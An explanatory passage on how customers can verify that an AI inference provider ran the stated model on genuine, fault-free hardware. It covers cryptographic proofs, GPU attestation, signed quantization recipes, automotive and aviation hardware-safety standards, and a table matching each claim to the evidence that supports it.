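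A cryptographic proof lets a provider convince a customer that it carried out a stated computation, without the customer repeating the work or trusting the machine. But these proofs are slow to produce. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving an answer of 2,000 tokens would take more than 18 days, plus another 23 days for a preparatory step.

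*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proposes proofs for a sample of a model's layers, but incorrect computation can remain in the unchecked parts. The proof system also uses fixed-point numbers, so the model it covers is not numerically the same as the original, and showing that the two behave alike requires separate evidence. The paper therefore treats a commitment to a computation and good measured behaviour as separate assurances, because the commitment does not establish the computation's quality and the behaviour does not establish which computation ran.

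### Signed statements from the hardware

Exact outputs cannot show that a physical GPU did the work, because an emulator can produce the same bits. Hardware attestation provides evidence on this point. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a statement about itself. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), a customer can verify that a GPU is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper chip running in confidential-computing mode. The signed statement also covers the GPU's firmware and configuration.

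A similar statement from the server's processor covers the software loaded at the start. Together with encrypted memory and connections, this is meant to stop the server's operator from reading or altering the computation. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that the protection reduced the throughput of well-configured inference by about 1% to 3%. The loss was 30% to 40% with unsuitable settings, and 10% to 13% for training on eight GPUs. Both authors work for a company in the confidential-computing business, but they say that NVIDIA independently reports a similarly small loss. They did not test whether the protection withstands an attack.

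The operator of a data centre has physical access to the machines. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that protected environments on these machines are not designed to be secure against a physical attacker, so customers have to judge the physical setting separately. They must also trust the manufacturer's keys. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), NVIDIA's attestation also does not show where a machine is.

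Attestation does not test the arithmetic, so a GPU with a damaged multiplier can still sign a valid statement about its identity and firmware. Recomputation can show that a result was right, but not which physical chip produced it. A customer who wants to verify both the chip and the result therefore needs both attestation and recomputation.

The signed statement also has to cover the right files. A provider may sign a model's original weights but serve a quantized version of them. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines whether an outsider can check such a version by rebuilding it. For a common file format, this requires the signature to cover the quantization recipe for each group of weights, a compiler setting that affects rounding, and a fingerprint of the importance matrix. This matrix, computed from calibration data, determines which weights the quantization preserves most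 accurately. A fingerprint of the calibration data would not be enough, because an outsider could not recompute the matrix exactly on the processors tested. With the same inputs and the right compiler setting, independent builds matched exactly on all the platforms tested, but as of September 2026 this setting was not the default.

Confidential computing can also make timing harder to study. Asad and Grunseid report that the GPU's normal timers become unreliable in this mode, sometimes giving negative durations, and that detailed profiling is switched off. NVIDIA restricts these tools because precise timings could leak secrets. Customers can still time whole answers, but engineers have less data to explain why one was late.

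### What safety standards ask of hardware

Under safety standards for cars and aircraft, good behaviour of the whole system is not sufficient evidence about its electronics. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, has separate parts for hardware and software. Developers have to estimate how often each hardware component fails and show what share of those failures is harmless or controlled by a safety mechanism.

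At the strictest level, this share should be at least 99% for faults that could cause danger on their own, and the target for dangerous random hardware failures is below 10⁻⁸ per hour. If the relevant components together fail once per million hours, and safety mechanisms deal with 99% of these failures, the remaining rate is 10⁻⁸ per hour. Test drives alone cannot realistically support such a low figure, so engineers rely on component data, analysis and fault injection.

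In lockstep execution, a common safety mechanism, two processor cores run the same instructions, often a few clock cycles apart, and a circuit compares their results. The delay makes it less likely that one electrical disturbance causes the same error in both. Lockstep gives the detection premise a physical basis, because almost any fault that changes one core's result also produces a mismatch. It does not detect a design error in both cores or a mistake in the program.

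DO-254 covers electronic hardware in aircraft, and its companion, DO-178C, covers software. Under DO-254, developers state what the hardware must do and link each requirement to the design and to a result that verifies it. For the most critical functions, DO-254 adds methods such as elemental analysis, which checks whether the tests exercised each element of the design. A black-box test cannot show this, because a tester who sees only outputs doesn't know which circuits produced them. The buyer of a commercial GPU would have the same difficulty, because NVIDIA does not publish the internal design of its tensor cores.

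### Matching the evidence to the claim

No single kind of evidence covers all five claims. The table lists the most useful evidence for each and the assumptions that remain even if every check succeeds.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Assumptions left over |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the stated chip, number format and software are in use | Attestation for the chip and the loaded software; recomputation with a shared seed, or bit for bit, for the weights and numerics | The manufacturer's keys are safe and nobody has tampered with the machine; the signed files are the ones that answer customers; the threshold separates honest systems from altered ones |
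| Adequacy: the arithmetic is good enough for the task | An equivalence test on representative tasks; for small networks, a robustness proof that includes rounding | Actual use resembles the tasks tested; the deployed arithmetic follows the proof's rounding model; the certifying program is correct |
| Absence of faults: the hardware computes correctly | Repeated calculations on a second chip, checksums and regular testing of the whole fleet; for safety-critical chips, lockstep and measured fault coverage | Real faults resemble the ones that engineers injected; the two chips share no design error; faults too rare or too small to detect do no harm |
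| Timing: answers arrive before the deadline | Measurements under realistic load; for simple processors, static timing analysis | The load in use is no heavier than in the test; the model of the processor is correct |
| Persistence: earlier results still hold | A signed record of the configuration, with new attestation and reference runs after every change and at random times | Nothing relevant changes between checks; the provider cannot recognise the checks; ageing chips do not fail before the next one |
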